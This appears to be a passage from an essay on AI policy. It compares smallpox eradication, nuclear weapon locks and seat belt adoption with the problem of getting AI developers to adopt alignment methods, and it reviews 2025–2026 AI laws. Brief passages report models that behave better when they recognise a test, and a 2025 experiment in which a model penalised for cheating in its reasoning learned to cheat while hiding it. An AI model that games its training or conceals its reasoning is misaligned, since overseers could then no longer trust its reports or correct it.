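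The WHO started an intensified campaign against smallpox in January 1967. A new forked needle cost half a cent, and health workers could sterilise and reuse it hundreds of times. It let each vial vaccinate four times as many people, and a villager could learn to use it in 15 minutes. The campaign also shifted from vaccinating whole populations to finding outbreaks, isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them. Within two years, 17 of the 21 countries in western and central Africa were free of smallpox. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in October 1977.

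### Who paid, and why it nearly failed

Between 1967 and 1979, foreign donors contributed $98 million to the campaign against smallpox, and the countries with the disease spent about $200 million. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, as saying that with few exceptions these countries spent little more than they were already spending to control smallpox.

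In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett gives these estimates of the yearly gain:

| Who gained | Yearly benefit in 1967 dollars |
|---|---|
| India | $722 million |
| All developing countries | At least $1,000 million |
| United States | $150 million |
| All industrial countries | $350 million |
| World | $1,350 million |

Rich countries gained from smallpox eradication because they could stop vaccinating. In 1968 the United States spent $92.8 million on about 14 million smallpox vaccinations, and nine people died from complications. The Center for Global Development reports that the country now saves as much every 26 days as it contributed in total to the eradication campaign.

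Barrett values the world's gain at $45 billion, using a discount rate of 3% a year, and divides it by the $98 million in foreign aid to get a ratio of 459 to 1. Counting the affected countries' $200 million as a cost too lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1. *Global Disease Eradication*, an earlier draft paper by Barrett, gives about 90 to 1, which matches the same figures at a discount rate of 5%.

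The draft also explains that eradicating a disease requires every country to reach a threshold of immunity. If each infected person would infect *R*₀ others in a population with no immunity, the disease dies out in a country once a share of at least 1 − 1/*R*₀ is immune. This threshold is 83% for polio, which has an *R*₀ of about 6, and 92% for a disease twice as contagious.

A country that eliminates smallpox while its neighbours still have it must keep vaccinating in case the disease returns. But once every other country has eliminated it, the last one can get rid of both the disease and the cost of vaccination. If that saving exceeds the cost of elimination, each country will do its part provided it expects the others to do theirs. Economists call this a coordination game, in which countries can reach a good result without threats, and Barrett thinks smallpox was one.

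Other diseases may be harder to eradicate. Suppose elimination would save the last country 2 a year, worth about 67 today at a discount rate of 3%, and would cost it 80. Self-interest will not lead it to eliminate the disease, even if the rest of the world would gain thousands. Other countries would have to pay it at least 13 or find some way to compel it.

Smallpox nearly survived despite the favourable incentives. Barrett (2007) explains in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, so success depended on aid from the others. Donors were reluctant to provide it, although theory suggested they had enough to gain. The first budget for the intensified campaign, about $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, passed by two votes. For the first seven years, donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

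The campaign also benefited from the support of both the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* attributes this support partly to each country's interest in the result and partly to the independence of the health experts who did the work. Barrett suspects that the same campaign would fail today. He points out in Resources that Somalia had a government that could help contain the last outbreak in 1977, but that government fell in 1991.

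### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear locks had far fewer potential users than the vaccine, but some were enemies. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe. Local commanders did not have to decide whether to adopt the lock, because it came with the weapon.

Sharing the locks with other nuclear states was harder. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) compares several American decisions and argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. The Americans could describe the early locks to the Soviet Union in general terms, but engineers built later ones deep into the weapon, so sharing those would have meant discussing how the weapon worked.

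That concern affected later decisions. When Chinese scientists sought help with locks in the 1990s, the United States refused, partly because it feared revealing its own designs. After the attacks of September 2001, it spent up to about $100 million on training and equipment, such as night-vision goggles, to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, but it withheld its lock technology. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

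The United States cooperated more closely with Russia in the 1990s, when scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had begun to work together directly. Ding considers such relationships important for sharing complex safety technology, because much of what engineers know is hard to write down. This is a reason for alignment researchers at rival companies and in rival countries to get to know each other before anyone has a breakthrough to share.

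Fitting a lock does not guarantee that people use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the US Strategic Air Command kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros, so that nothing would delay a launch. The US Air Force has denied this.

### The seat belt

Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern three-point seat belt after working on aircraft ejection seats. Volvo applied for a patent in August 1958, but was not certain to get it because a different three-point belt already existed, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. Volvo fitted the belt in its cars from 1959. It let other manufacturers use the design "without payment or claims", according to Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives*.

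In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which found that the belt reduced the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* reports that the study helped persuade American regulators to make car manufacturers fit belts. The design was now free, supported by good evidence and usable in any car, but most people still did not wear it. CDC figures show that fewer than 6% of the people who died in American passenger vehicles between 1982 and 1984 had been using a belt or other restraint.

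The table's German figures come from *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an article by the German patent office (DPMA). The American figures come from the National Academies and from two publications by the US road safety agency (NHTSA), *Occupant Protection* (2013) and *Seat Belt Use in 2024* (2025).

| Place and time | Circumstances | People wearing belts |
|---|---|---|
| United States, some 1973 models | Buzzers and lights, but no law on wearing belts | About 28% |
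| West Germany, before August 1984 | Compulsory since 1976, but no fine | About 60% |
| West Germany, after August 1984 | A fine of 40 marks | Over 90% |
| United States, 1994 | Laws in most states | 58% |
| United States, 2011 | Laws in 49 states | 84% |
| United States, 2024 | Laws in 49 states | 91.2% |

The German figures are the clearer evidence for enforcement, because drivers had already been required to wear belts for eight years and only the fine was new. The American rise took decades, and public campaigns and better reminders probably helped too. NHTSA's *Restraint Use and Motorcycle Helmet Use Laws* notes that in 2022, police in 34 states could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while in 15 others they needed another reason.

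American regulators also tried to enforce the rule through the design of cars. Many 1974 models would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated this so much that within the year Congress banned regulators from requiring it.

The last people to adopt a safety measure may be the ones who need it most. According to NHTSA's *Seat Belts*, 88.5% of Americans wore belts at the time of its count, but 48% of the vehicle occupants who died in 2015 were not wearing one. Belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front by 45% in cars and 60% in light trucks. If belts had been the only difference between the two groups, the unbelted 11.5% would have accounted for only a fifth to a quarter of the deaths. Presumably they also drove faster, drank more or took other risks. An AI developer that refuses a published safety method could also be careless in other ways.

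### Four instruments for an alignment method

There are four ways to increase adoption in these cases: make the method cheap and easy to use, pay or equip those who are slow to adopt it, require it by law, or include it in a product that people already want.

The forked needle is the best example of making a breakthrough easier to adopt. It was cheap, and it let people with very little training give the smallpox vaccine. Software that works with a developer's existing training system and comes with tested settings would similarly let a company use an alignment method without its own team of specialists.

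Developers could also cut the cost of safety checks by targeting them, as the smallpox campaign did when it switched from vaccinating everyone to containing outbreaks. Suppose a developer doubles its computing bill by having a second model check everything the first one does. If a simple probe adds 0.1% to the original bill and picks out the most suspicious 2% of the work for the second model to check, the extra cost falls from 100% to 2.1%. The saving is worthwhile only if the probe misses very little of the work that needs checking.

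Paying laggards helps when they are willing to adopt a method but can't afford it. The Montreal Protocol, an agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, compensated developing countries from 1990 for the extra cost of giving up these chemicals and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. For alignment, governments or leading companies could pay a poorer developer's alignment tax and restrict its supply of advanced chips if it still refused to adopt the method.

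A developer could also take the money and spend less of its own on safety. If it had already planned to spend 5 on alignment, a grant of 5 might in effect pay for faster development of a rival product. Help in kind is harder to divert, and foreign donors gave much of their help against smallpox as vaccine and equipment. For AI, this could mean visiting engineers, a free monitoring service or computing time reserved for safety tests. However, a developer may not want a competitor's engineers in its building, as Pakistan did not want an American lock in its weapons.

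Legal requirements are better suited to developers who can afford a method but see no benefit in it. Germany's small fine for not wearing a seat belt was enough because police could see whether a driver was wearing one. An inspector can't tell from talking to a finished model whether its developer used an alignment method. Enforcement would require independent tests, access to training records and protection for employees who report violations.

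The law would also have to require companies both to install safeguards and to use them. Germany required seat belts in new cars from 1974 but didn't require anyone to wear them until 1976. A company could build a safeguard into its model but switch it off for internal work, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Supplying the method ready-made avoids most of these difficulties for businesses that build on someone else's model. If the original model is well aligned, or the cloud company that runs it monitors it by default, thousands of customers are protected without making any decision. This approach does much less for the companies that train the most capable models, because they make the product themselves. They might buy training software or computers with built-in safety features, but they have the skill to remove those features. People will also resist a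 built-in safeguard that gets in their way too often, as they did with the 1974 cars.

### What AI law requires

By late 2026 several laws covered the safety of the most capable models but left the choice of methods largely to the developers.

| Measure | Legal force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect models from theft |
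| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Write a safety framework, set limits on acceptable risk and justify the safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

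The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, so publishing information about a model is not enough, but the Act does not require a particular technique.

The code of practice comes closest to naming methods. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign it must consider four risks, including losing control of a model. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests and making its chain of thought easier to inspect. A company can choose other safeguards if it shows they are adequate. It can also decline to sign,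 as Meta did, and demonstrate compliance with the Act in another way.

California's SB 53 requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it decides what to commit to, so it can make a fine less likely by keeping its commitments vague.

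The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this prohibition and brought the bill much closer to California's law. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

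President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. An outside auditor could find that a company ignores its own rules, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to make the company change.

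None of these measures requires a particular alignment method. A comparable law for cars would require each manufacturer to publish and follow a plan for protecting passengers, but would not require seat belts.

The American laws are also poorly targeted for a weakest-link problem. Their main duties fall on developers with high revenue, including those with the best safety grades, while a smaller company with a dangerous model has lighter duties. The EU's threshold is based on computing power, not revenue, so it covers smaller companies too, but only if they offer their models in Europe. SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which might give smaller teams computing power if the state funds it.

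### Whether to require a method before the science is settled

The best argument for requiring a method is that the requirement could free developers from a race none of them wants. In the earlier example of two racing developers, a law requiring both to split their computing equally between performance and safety would raise each one's payoff from 31.9 to 40.3. Developers might therefore support a rule they would not follow alone, though a competitor outside the country could still undercut them. A requirement would also create a market for cheaper ways to comply.

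Lawmakers sometimes require a safety measure before people agree that it works. Germany made wearing seat belts compulsory when many Germans thought the evidence for them was insufficient. But regulators had data from thousands of real accidents, and they could see within a few years whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can collect similar data on AI catastrophes. A regulator who chose an alignment method today would have to rely on tests of current models, some of which behave better when they recognise a test.

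A premature requirement could even make models more dangerous. Suppose a law had required developers to show that their models' written reasoning contained no plans to cheat. The easiest way to comply would be to penalise such reasoning during training. When OpenAI tried this in a 2025 experiment, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Developers could also stop looking for better methods once they met the legal minimum.

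Another objection is that everyone would depend on the same method. Suppose there are five developers and every method has a 60% chance of working. If the law makes them all use the same one, there is a 60% chance that all five systems are safe. If they use five different methods that succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five are safe is only 8%, but the chance that at least one is safe is 99%. A common method is therefore better if a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, but worse if one safe system could protect everyone from the rest. A law could get some of both benefits by setting a minimum and letting developers add other methods.

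Different governments might also require different training methods. Developers already have to follow separate rules in the EU, California and New York, and Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315. A company can usually meet two sets of reporting duties with some extra paperwork, but two training methods might not work together on the same model.

For now, the case for requiring a specific method of alignment training is weak, but there is a stronger case for requiring measures that would be useful whichever method succeeds. Regulators could require developers to monitor nearly all internal use of their most capable models, give independent testers enough time to test models before release, and report whether each new model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. Compliance with these requirements is easier to verify than alignment, and the measures would produce evidence about which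 methods work.

Governments could also prepare to act quickly if a method is shown to work. In 1984, New York passed the first American law requiring people to wear seat belts, 25 years after Volvo started fitting them. If open-weight models remain about four months behind the leading models, a legislature that began to debate a new method only after its discovery would probably be too late. It could instead authorize a regulator in advance to require a method that passes agreed independent tests, and make each requirement expire after a year or two unless the method still works on the latest models.
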